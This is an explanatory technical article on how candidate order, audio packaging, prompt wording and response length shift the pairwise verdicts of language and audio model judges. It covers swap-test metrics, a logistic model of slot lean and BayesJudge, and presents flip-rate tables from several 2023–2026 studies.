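# How candidate order, audio concatenation and response length change the pairwise verdicts of language and audio model judges

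## Model judges and the changes that should not alter a verdict

A model judge is a language model or audio model that evaluates the outputs of other systems. A team with two versions of a chatbot, or two speech synthesisers, can pay people to compare the outputs or ask a capable model which is better. Researchers call the second practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that word overlap is a poor measure of the quality of a story or a set of instructions. A model judge can read the whole answer, gives reasons, and costs far less than a panel of people, but its verdict can change even when the two candidates stay the same.

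### What a judge receives and returns

A judge usually receives an instruction, one or more candidate responses, and criteria for judging them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the instruction was a user's question about business etiquette in Japan and the candidates were answers from two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. The judge was GPT-4. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and required a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. GPT-4 chose the first answer, writing that it was more detailed and better organised because it covered dress code and language.

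Audio judges work in much the same way. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-Audio two clips of synthetic English speech and asked it to compare their clarity, naturalness and overall quality. The model had to reply in text with its reasoning and a label, "1" or "2". The researchers used only pairs whose mean opinion scores (MOS, the average of human listeners' ratings from 1 to 5) differed by more than one point. On 200 such pairs, the judge picked the higher-scoring clip 70.5% of the time. People doing the same task picked it 71.0% of the time, so listeners often disagree with the MOS ranking even when the gap is more than a point.

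### Pairwise verdicts, pointwise scores and ties

Both examples use pairwise evaluation, in which the judge sees two candidates together and names a winner. In pointwise evaluation, the judge rates one candidate at a time, say from 1 to 10. Pointwise evaluation scales better because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of systems. Ranking 13 systems takes 13 sets of ratings but 78 pairings. However, Zheng and colleagues noted that separate ratings may miss small differences between two answers.

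Judges can do much worse when they score answers one at a time than when they compare them directly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. The pointwise scale ran from 0 to 100, but the judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave the two answers equal scores on 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the same answers directly and was allowed to declare a tie, it did so on 3.9%. Pointwise scoring captured 21.1% of the possible gain over random choice, while direct comparison captured 61.2%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer. In audio, when Manakul and colleagues turned pointwise speech-quality ratings into winners, accuracy without worked examples was between 46.5% and 52.8% on three datasets, which is close to chance. Direct comparison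 gave 65.5% to 70.5%.

Some protocols fall between the two. A judge can see both candidates in one prompt and score each, and the experimenter then picks the candidate with the higher score as the winner. This still counts as a comparison here, because each score may depend on the other candidate and on which came first.

Designers also have to decide whether the judge may declare a tie. Gu and colleagues distinguish a two-option mode, which forces a choice, a three-option mode with a tie, and a four-option mode that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". The speech-quality prompt above forced a choice. For spoken answers to questions, Manakul and colleagues allowed a tie but told the judge to use it sparingly. These details affect any count of unstable verdicts. If two candidates are equal, a forced choice must rest on something other than quality, and a small change in the input can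 reverse it. A judge that may declare a tie can give a stable answer in that case, though it can also return a tie when the comparison is merely hard. Experimenters often record a tie themselves when two calls to the judge disagree.

### What people do with the verdicts

The most visible use of model judges is in leaderboards. LMSYS, the research group behind the chatbot-voting site Chatbot Arena, added a GPT-4-graded test to its public ranking in June 2023 (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). For speech, Manakul and colleagues used a model judge to rank 13 systems that take spoken instructions and answer aloud, and the result correlated at 0.91 with human raters' ranking.

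Systems also use judges for best-of-n selection, in which the system generates several answers to one prompt and delivers the one the judge picks. Averages are less reassuring here than on a leaderboard, because the user receives only that one answer.

The third use is training. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges that label the better of two responses so that developers can train a new model to produce more of the preferred kind. If the judge favors long answers, the new model can learn to produce longer ones.

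### How a model produces a verdict

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The verdict is one or a few of these tokens, so the choice between "A" and "B" depends on everything earlier in the sequence, including the order of the candidates, the wording of the criteria and any explanation the model has already written.

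Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, asked model judges for an explanation before the scores, so that the explanation could affect the scores. A common prompt of the time asked for the scores first. Putting the explanation first raised GPT-4's agreement with human annotators from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. The test had 80 questions, so GPT-4's gain amounts to about three of them.

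A setting called temperature controls how the model picks. If $z_i$ is the number that the model computes for token $i$, the probability of that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose "A" and "B" are the only possible tokens and the logit for "A" is higher by 0.4. The model then writes "A" about 60% of the time at temperature 1 and about 69% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always takes the top token, which is why experimenters choose 0 when they want a fixed answer and a higher temperature when they want varied samples. Temperature 0 removes the random draw but doesn't change the logits. If "A" still has the higher logit after the candidates swap places, the judge has picked whichever answer came first, and repeating the calls at temperature 0 will not remove that contradiction.

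An audio model must first convert sound into a sequence. A common design, according to *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), connects an existing audio encoder to a language model through a light projection layer. *FireRedAudio* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, describes the steps for one such model. The model measures the energy in different frequency bands of the waveform 100 times per second of audio. An encoder processes these measurements in windows of up to 30 seconds. An adapter then compresses the encoder's output to 12.5 vectors per second of audio, in the same format that the language model uses internally for text tokens. The model inserts these vectors into the sequence where the clip belongs, then writes its text reply token by token.

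The other approach converts sound into discrete tokens. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a codec replaces each 25 milliseconds of audio with one of 4,096 codes, and markers show where the audio starts and ends. A ten-second clip becomes 400 tokens, compared with 125 vectors in FireRedAudio. Both designs place the recording in the same sequence as the text, so one of two clips has to come first, just as with written candidates.

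### Changes that carry no information about quality

Four kinds of change leave the candidates and the question as they were, and a sound verdict should survive all of them.

When two candidate answers swap places, the judge should still choose the same answer, so the winning slot should change. If the same slot wins both times, the result is an order flip. GPT-4's verdict on Japanese etiquette flipped in this way. When Vicuna's answer was moved to the front, GPT-4 called it the more detailed of the two, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Both of GPT-4's explanations cited things the answers really contained, so a reader who saw only one explanation would have had little reason to doubt it. A single flip does not establish position bias, which is a systematic preference for one slot regardless of the answer in it. This bias is called primacy if it favors the first slot and recency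 if it favors the second.

*Packaging the clips differently.* This change exists only for audio. An experimenter can send two clips as distinct segments in one call (separate input) or concatenate them into one recording, usually with a silence or a tone between them (joined input). Commercial interfaces permit both. Google's *Audio understanding*, a guide to Gemini, shows text and audio as separate parts of a request, and the older *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* set no limit on the number of files in a prompt. The older guide also stated that Gemini merges multiple channels into one, so an experimenter could not keep the candidates separate by putting one in each stereo channel. A listener would face the same question under either packaging, but the model receives different input. In a design like FireRedAudio's, two short joined clips would pass through the encoder in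 a single window.

"Which answer is better?" and "Choose the better answer" mean the same thing, so if a judge picks a different winner when one prompt replaces the other, the change is called a rewording flip. Adding a criterion, or putting new emphasis on an existing one, changes the question and may properly change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues only renamed the two assistants. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first slot on 75.0% of pairs under the original names and 11.2% under the new ones. Much of what had looked like a preference for a position was apparently a preference for the name "Assistant A".

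Repeating a call with identical input and settings should give the same verdict. If the verdict changes, that is a repeat flip. Above temperature 0, some repeat flips are bound to happen on close pairs. They also make every other test harder to interpret, because testing a swapped or reworded prompt also involves a second call, and some of the verdict changes might have happened even with the original prompt.

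How much a flipped verdict matters depends on the pair. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that researchers have been too hard on judges for inconsistency, because it is concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, where it is to be expected and a wrong verdict does little damage to an overall ranking. This is a fair defence of using judges for ranking, but it helps less when someone has to act on a single verdict, as in best-of-n selection.

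### Why length is different

Unlike the four changes above, a change in length can justify a different verdict, because a longer answer may contain a step that the shorter one omits, a useful example or a necessary warning. Length bias (also called verbosity bias) is a preference for the longer or shorter candidate beyond what its content merits. Detecting it therefore requires knowing what the extra words contribute, as well as how often the longer answer wins.

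To test whether judges favor length itself, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time (two of 23). This is good evidence that Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 are biased toward longer answers, but it covers only the crudest kind of padding, and most real differences in length mix substance and filler. The standard prompt hardly helps, since it tells the judge to reward "level of detail" and also to disregard length. In speech, a recording can also last longer either because it holds more words or because the speaker is slow.

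### The experiments of 2023

Model judging and the main criticism of it both emerged within a few weeks in the spring of 2023. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and reported that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched human experts' 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent when the answers were swapped. Counting these cases as ties lowered agreement to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%.

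Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using ChatGPT itself as the judge. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second, so an experimenter could have made either model the clear winner by choosing the order. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction not to let order affect the decision. GPT-4 favored the first position on the same answers, giving Vicuna 51.3% of the questions when it came first and 23.8% when it came second. When Vicuna was compared with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, GPT-4 gave it 92.5% in both positions, and swapping the order changed its verdict on only four questions. Swapping the order still changed ChatGPT's verdict on 42, despite the much wider gap in quality.

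## Telling slot preference from noise when the order is swapped

ChatGPT changed its verdict on 42 of the 80 Vicuna–Alpaca questions (52.5%) when the order was swapped. A judge that chose at random on every call would contradict itself about as often, so the count doesn't show whether ChatGPT favoured a slot or had no stable preference. The two problems need different remedies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends voting over repeated calls to deal with random variation, and randomising the order to deal with a slot preference.

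### Sorting the outcomes of a swap

To test for order dependence, an experimenter shows the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge may declare ties, the two verdicts can combine in four ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the names below, and the counts are an invented example of 100 pairs.

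| Verdicts in the two orders | Name | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same candidate wins twice | Consistent winner | 50 |
| Same slot wins twice | Strict reversal | 20 |
| Tie in one order, a winner in the other | Tie/preference disagreement | 20 |
| Tie in both orders | Stable abstention | 10 |

Strict reversals are order flips, so the order flip rate here is 20%. Adding the pairs that tie in just one order brings total order disagreement to 40%. Winner coverage, the share of pairs on which the same candidate wins in both orders, is 50%. Zarei and colleagues also compute a "tie-adjusted bias", which excludes every pair with a tie in either order. Here it is 20 out of 70, or 29%. Under a forced choice, only the first two rows of the table remain, so the flip rate equals total disagreement.

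*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, instead counts a pair as order-sensitive if the winner reverses or if one or both orders produce a tie. Under that rule, 50% of the same 100 pairs would be order-sensitive. The benchmark also treats the pair as the unit of analysis, because counting each pair's two verdicts as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

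These measures can move in opposite directions. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare news summaries, with the source article at the start of the prompt. When they added a tie option, strict reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%, because the judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders on 26.4% of pairs. Coverage fell from 72.9% to 48.2%. A judge that declared a tie every time would have 0% disagreement and 0% coverage.

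The flip rate also doesn't show which slot the judge favors. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values of language models, splits the flip rate into a primacy rate (the first slot wins in both orders) and a recency rate (the second slot wins in both orders). If the first slot won in both orders on 16 of the 20 reversed pairs in the table, the primacy rate would be 16% and the recency rate 4%.

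### Comparing a candidate with itself

Another way to test for slot preference is to put the same candidate in both slots, so that only the slot or chance can decide the winner. The slot rate on identical candidates is the share of these calls on which the judge picks a given slot, usually the first. A judge with no slot preference should have a rate near 50% if it must pick a winner, and should nearly always declare a tie if ties are allowed.

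Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran 4,000 such comparisons on each of three text judges in *The Format is the Filter*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a tie on 95.8% of them and Qwen3.5-9B on 99.6%, but Nemotron-3-Nano did so on only 42.3%. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92 on a scale from −2 (a strong win for the second slot) to +2 (a strong win for the first).

The same researchers also compared different candidates, 500 per judge, in both orders. On this scale, a preference for a candidate changes sign when the candidate moves to the other slot, whereas a preference for a slot keeps its sign. Averaging the two verdicts therefore cancels the candidate preference and leaves the slot preference. Nemotron's slot preference was +0.89, close to its result on identical candidates. DeepSeek and Qwen each leaned by 0.33 points towards the second slot, although they had shown almost no preference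 in the identical test. That test therefore confirms only Nemotron's slot bias, although Gondara and colleagues take it as confirmation of slot bias more broadly. A judge that favours a slot when the texts differ can probably still recognise two identical texts and declare a tie. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) ruled out ties by measuring the slot rate on identical clips with a choice between A and B only.

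### How often noise alone produces a flip

A small model makes it possible to work out what noise and slot preference each do to the flip rate. Let $d$ be the quality gap in favour of the candidate in the first slot, as the judge perceives it, and let $b$ be the judge's lean towards the first slot. The chance that the judge picks the first slot is

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}.$$

When $d+b$ is 0 the chance is 50%, and when it is 2 the chance is 88%. Swapping the candidates changes the sign of $d$ but not of $b$. If $p_1$ is the chance of picking the first slot in the original order and $p_2$ the chance after the swap, and if the two calls are independent, the same slot wins twice with probability

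$$F = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The first term is the primacy rate and the second is the recency rate.

| Quality gap $d$ | Slot lean $b$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Flip rate | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 78% | 1% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 21% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 50% | 49% | 1% |

An unbiased judge flips on half of all pairs when the candidates are equal. When one candidate is clearly better, it flips on 21% of pairs if each call has a 12% chance of going the wrong way. So a fairly high flip rate doesn't prove position bias. The first and last rows have the same flip rate, although one judge leans toward neither slot and the other leans heavily toward one.

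Above 50% the flip rate becomes more informative. The formula can be rearranged as

$$F = \tfrac12\left[1 + (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)\right],$$

which exceeds one half only if the same slot is the likelier winner in both orders. This happens when the lean is larger than the quality gap. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, derive the same ceiling: a judge with a stable preference and independent noise reverses on at most 50% of pairs. In their tests Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8%. If Gemma ignored the content altogether, it would have to pick the first slot about 88% of the time to produce that rate, which is almost exactly the second row of the table. Llama 3.1 reversed on 47.3% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%, and the researchers note that these rates alone could reflect either noise or a milder bias.

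The split between primacy and recency reversals can often distinguish slot preference from noise. A judge with no slot preference is as likely to pick the first slot both times as the second slot both times, however large the quality gap between the candidates, so an experimenter can treat each reversed pair as a fair coin toss. Among 20 reversed pairs, a split of 16 to 4 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 1% of the time, whereas a split of 12 to 8 or more uneven would occur about half the time.

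For forced choices, the primacy rate minus the recency rate is exactly twice the first slot's share of all verdicts, minus one. Awuni and colleagues report that the first slot took 77.8% of verdicts across their four judges, so the difference is about 56 points. The overall reversal rate was 55.4%, so in nearly every reversal the first slot must have won in both orders. This calculation is approximate because about 3% of calls were ties. Since each judge saw the same pairs, most of Llama's and Qwen's reversals must have been primacy too. Their instability therefore looks much more like position bias than the 50% ceiling alone can show.

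Random changes in verdicts also pull the flip rate towards 50%, which provides another check. Zarei and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts under two prompts that differed only in whether they offered a tie, an option the judge almost never took. With the article first, 11.0% of its verdicts changed between prompts. If those changes had been independent, the flip rate would have moved from 53.2% to 52.0%. Instead, it rose to 69.8% and the first slot's share of verdicts rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, so the change in wording evidently strengthened the judge's preference for that slot.

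A low flip rate is weak evidence that a judge has no lean, especially if the test pairs were easy. With $b=1$ and $d=4$, the judge flips on 5% of pairs, compared with 4% if $b$ were 0. On equal candidates, the same lean raises the rate from 50% to 61%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges that its own swap test could have missed a small position effect on close pairs because it used two systems of unequal quality.

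### Recovering the lean from repeated calls

Repeating the calls in each order makes it possible to estimate $d$ and $b$ for a single pair. Suppose the judge picks the first slot on 90% of calls in the original order and on 40% after the swap. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, so

$$d+b = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20, \qquad -d+b = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41.$$

Half the sum gives $b \approx 0.90$, and half the difference gives $d \approx 1.30$. The judge does prefer the candidate that started in the first slot, but it also favours the slot itself, and would pick the first candidate 71% of the time if the two were equal. An experimenter who ran only the original order would know that $d+b$ was 2.20 but not how much of it came from quality and how much from position.

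Precise estimates need many calls. With 20 calls in each order, an approximate 95% interval for $b$ runs from 0.04 to 1.75. With 100 in each order, it runs from 0.51 to 1.28. The corresponding flip rate of 42% would not have revealed the slot preference, because noise alone can produce flip rates up to 50%.

At temperature 0, repeating a call usually doesn't help, because the judge gives the same answer every time. The observed rates are then 0 or 1, and their log-odds are infinite. If the interface exposes the probabilities of the verdict tokens, and the judge states its verdict before any explanation, one call in each order is enough. Otherwise the experimenter has to pool many pairs. Halving the temperature doubles both $d$ and $b$, so leans are comparable only at the same temperature. As the temperature approaches 0, the model predicts a flip on exactly those pairs where the lean is larger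 than the quality gap.

The model rests on several assumptions:

- The judge must choose a winner, and its calls are independent.
- The perceived quality gap has the same size in both orders.
- The lean adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders.

Two rates from one pair are not enough to test these assumptions, because for any two rates, some values of $d$ and $b$ fit perfectly. The last two assumptions could fail if, for example, the first answer changes what the judge looks for in the second. Pooling many pairs adds the assumption that the lean is the same for all of them. The lean also depends on both the judge and the prompt. For three of the four judges Zarei and colleagues tested, moving the source article from after the summaries to before them switched which slot the judge favoured.

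### The swap likelihood in BayesJudge

The logistic form appears in the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, where each competitor has a strength and the difference between two strengths sets the odds that one beats the other. *DIAL* (2026) credits Davidson and Beaver (1977) with adding an order effect within each pair. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same structure for model judges, adding a position term to the difference in ability.

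Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, extend it to judges that may declare ties. For candidates A and B, their model uses three quantities: $\theta$ measures the preference for A, $\tau$ sets how readily the pair produces a tie, and $\beta$ is the judge's position parameter. The chances of the three verdicts are

$$\big(P(A),\,P(\text{tie}),\,P(B)\big) = \frac{\big(e^{\theta+s\beta},\; e^{\tau},\; e^{-\theta-s\beta}\big)}{e^{\theta+s\beta}+e^{\tau}+e^{-\theta-s\beta}},$$

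where $s$ is $+1$ if A comes first and $-1$ if B does. A positive $\beta$ favours the first slot and a negative one the second. The log-odds of A against B are $2\theta+2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta-2\beta$ when B does, and $\tau$ cancels out. In the notation used above, $d$ is therefore $2\theta$ with A in the first slot, and $b$ is $2\beta$. The judge in the repeated-calls example, with $b \approx 0.90$, would have a $\beta$ of about 0.45.

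The swap likelihood is the probability of the verdict in one order multiplied by the probability of the verdict in the other. Suppose the candidates are equal, ties are negligible, and the first slot wins in both orders. The likelihood of that result is 0.78 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.25 if $\beta$ is 0, so it is about three times as likely with the slot preference as without it. One pair is weak evidence, but a judge has the same $\beta$ for every pair, while $\theta$ and $\tau$ are specific to each pair. Evidence about $\beta$ therefore builds up over many pairs, without repeating the same call dozens of times.

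When ties are allowed, a position preference can make the two orders disagree without a strict reversal. With $\theta$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ all set to 1, the chance of a tie is 27% when A comes first, because quality and position both favour A, and 58% when B comes first, because the two effects cancel. Many pairs would then get a winner in one order and a tie in the other, so counting only strict reversals will miss part of the position effect.

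Zhang and colleagues also model the error patterns of individual human raters and update every estimate as new comparisons arrive. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated pairs with two simulated model judges. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.01 for the unbiased judge, whose true value was 0, and at 1.40 for the biased judge, whose true value was 2.0. They call the recovery accurate, but the second estimate has the right direction and understates the bias by 30%. The starting assumption that $\beta$ is probably near 0 may account for some of the shortfall. On real news summaries, their estimates for three judges ranged from almost no slot preference to a strong preference for the second slot.

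The model treats $\beta$ as constant across pairs and over time, and position is the only judge bias it includes. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding length in the same way, as a feature that changes sign when the candidates swap. This would not capture an ordinary preference for longer answers, which helps the same candidate in both orders and so can't be distinguished from quality in swapped data. The effect of position, by contrast, can be identified from the change of order within a pair, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains. That paper also found that correcting for a bias that wasn't there made the results worse. With a simulated unbiased judge, a model that included bias terms found 79% of the top-ranked items, compared with 86% for a model without them.

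### Accuracy near 50% and judges that never compare

When the correct answer is known, researchers often summarise a judge by $g$, the share of verdicts over both orders that pick the correct candidate. For forced choices, $g$ combines $L$, the share of pairs on which the judge flips by choosing the same slot twice, with $a$, its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

On a flipped pair, the judge picks each candidate once, so exactly one of its two verdicts is correct. These pairs contribute $L/2$ to overall accuracy. On every other pair it picks the same candidate twice and is either right both times or wrong both times, so these pairs contribute $(1-L)a$. Therefore

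$$g = \frac{L}{2} + (1-L)a, \qquad a = \frac{g-L/2}{1-L}.$$

If a judge picks the first slot every time, $L$ is 1 and $g$ is exactly 0.5. But $g$ is also 0.5 for a judge that always picks the same candidate in both orders and is right on half the pairs, and for one that picks at random. Someone who sees only $g$ might conclude that the comparison was too hard, when the judge had not compared the candidates. Park and colleagues found both kinds of failure among audio judges. One had $L=1.00$ and $g=0.50$. Another had $L=0.42$ and $g=0.49$; it chose the same clip in both orders on 58% of pairs but was right on only about 48% of those.

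The same ambiguity affects better scores. An accuracy of 70% can come from a judge that never flips and is right on 70% of pairs, or from one that flips on 60% and is right on the rest. Better handling of order could help only the second judge.

$a$ overstates how good a single verdict is, because requiring two matching verdicts filters out many errors. In the model above with $d=2$ and $b=0$, one call is correct 88% of the time, but when two calls agree on a candidate they are correct 98% of the time. The filter also keeps more of the easier pairs and, when researchers pool several judges, more verdicts from the stable ones. Awuni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family. Their estimate was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 over the pairs with consistent verdicts. They did not treat the larger figure as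 a corrected estimate, because the restriction had changed both the pairs and the mix of judges.

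## Candidate order in text judges

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped in about one in eight chat comparisons. When other researchers gave it pairs of news summaries and a different prompt, it picked the second slot in both orders for almost eight in ten pairs. How often a judge changes its verdict therefore depends on the prompt and the pairs as well as the judge, and so does the slot it favours.

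### Flip rates on two benchmarks

The lower figure comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026. The study measured order effects and repeatability together for 17 of them. Each of these 17 judged every pair in both orders, three to five times, at temperature 0. The researchers turned caching off so that repeated calls would produce fresh verdicts.

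The pairs came from two benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chat answers that human experts had also judged, with ties allowed. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs from mathematics, coding and other tasks, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. A pair counts as flipped if the two orders produce different verdicts, so on MT-Bench a tie in only one order can also count as a flip. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across the repeated runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

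| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 | 0.892 |
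| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Mean of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% | 0.944 | 0.913 |

On MT-Bench, even the worst judge flips less often than the 25% to 50% that Norman and colleagues cite from earlier work. The judges differ much more on JudgeBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro flips on seven of 350 pairs and GPT-4o-mini flips on 133. Llama 3.3 70B looks fairly stable on MT-Bench's chat answers but flips more than three times as often on JudgeBench, so a low flip rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

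The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, partly so that long reasoning would not use up the space for the verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a budget of 128 reasoning tokens. These models could flip more or less often with full reasoning.

Very small models can do far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the verdicts in the two orders disagreed on 25.3% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Noise alone can't explain 76.2%, even if a tie in only one order counts as disagreement. If the slot has no effect, the probabilities of choosing answer A, answer B or a tie are the same in either order, so two independent calls agree at least a third of the time. Noise can therefore produce disagreement on at most 67% of pairs. Llama 3 8B must have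 leaned towards one slot, though the figure doesn't show which.

### Stable verdicts that depend on order

Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench and also has the highest flip rate there. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox, but the two results are compatible, because a judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability and would flip on every pair.

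If a judge has no position preference, swapping the order should change its verdict about as often as repeating the same call. The researchers report how often a single run agrees with the majority of runs on the same pair. This gives a ceiling for repeat flips, because two runs disagree at most twice as often as one run departs from the majority. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, the ceiling is 1.0%, so almost all of its 18.9% flip rate comes from the order. For Minimax M2.7, the ceiling is 11.4% and the flip rate is 18.1%, so noise could explain a large share of its flips. Gemini 3.1 Pro flips on 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs, but its verdicts could differ on up to 2.2% of pairs with no swap at all, so those flips may have nothing to do with position.

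None of these figures shows which slot a judge favors. Norman and colleagues report a "position bias" for each judge on MT-Bench, but they define it as the absolute difference between the first slot's share of wins and one half, which doesn't show the direction either. The measure also appears to include ties in the total. If judges had to pick a winner, it could not exceed half the flip rate, but for Qwen 3 8B it is 0.192, slightly more than the flip rate of 0.189. With ties included, a judge that declared a tie on 10% of calls and split the rest evenly between the slots would score 0.05 despite favoring neither.

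### Slot counts on news summaries

Zhang and colleagues report the direction of order effects in the *BayesJudge* paper. They took 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, in which 16 systems summarized 100 news articles, and had three judges compare each pair in both orders at temperature 0. The prompt showed the article followed by the two summaries, and the judge could answer only A, B, or C for a tie.

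Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the response shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and the response shown first on only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second response, by 273 pairs to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict with the order on far fewer pairs, favouring the second response on 68 and the first on 38. This lean is small, and Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively position-invariant. However, if the pairs were independent and the model had no position preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

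Their estimates of the position parameter $\beta$ were −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek. These estimates imply that, if forced to choose between two equally good summaries, Haiku would pick the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek 55%.

Haiku's 12.3% and 16.4% in the previous study differ so much from these results that they look like another model's. The summaries, the prompt and the single-letter reply all differ between the two studies, so it's impossible to tell which difference matters most. A team that chose Haiku for its acceptable flip rate on chat answers could get verdicts on summaries that depend almost entirely on candidate order.

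### Moving the article

Zarei and colleagues changed the layout of the prompt but kept the summaries the same. They collected 200 science articles that *The Guardian* published between July and October 2025, late enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) each summarised every article, with a length limit that kept each summary close to a tenth of the article's length. The four summaries of each article form six pairs, which gives 1,200 pairs in all.

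The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. They had to choose summary A or B and rate their preference as slight, clear or decisive. The prompt presented summary A, then summary B, with the article either before them (the article-first layout) or after them (the summaries-first layout). Each judge compared every pair in both orders under both layouts, for a total of 19,200 forced-choice verdicts.

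| Judge | Layout | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | **52.3%** | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | **25.5%** | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | **10.7%** | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | **35.8%** | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | **15.4%** | 11.7% | 27.1% |
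| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | **40.2%** | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | **19.3%** | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11.3% | **12.3%** | 23.7% |

Bold marks the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. That slot has the higher rate in seven of the eight settings, all except GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Zarei and colleagues conclude that the judges favour the summary next to the article, whether that summary comes first or last.

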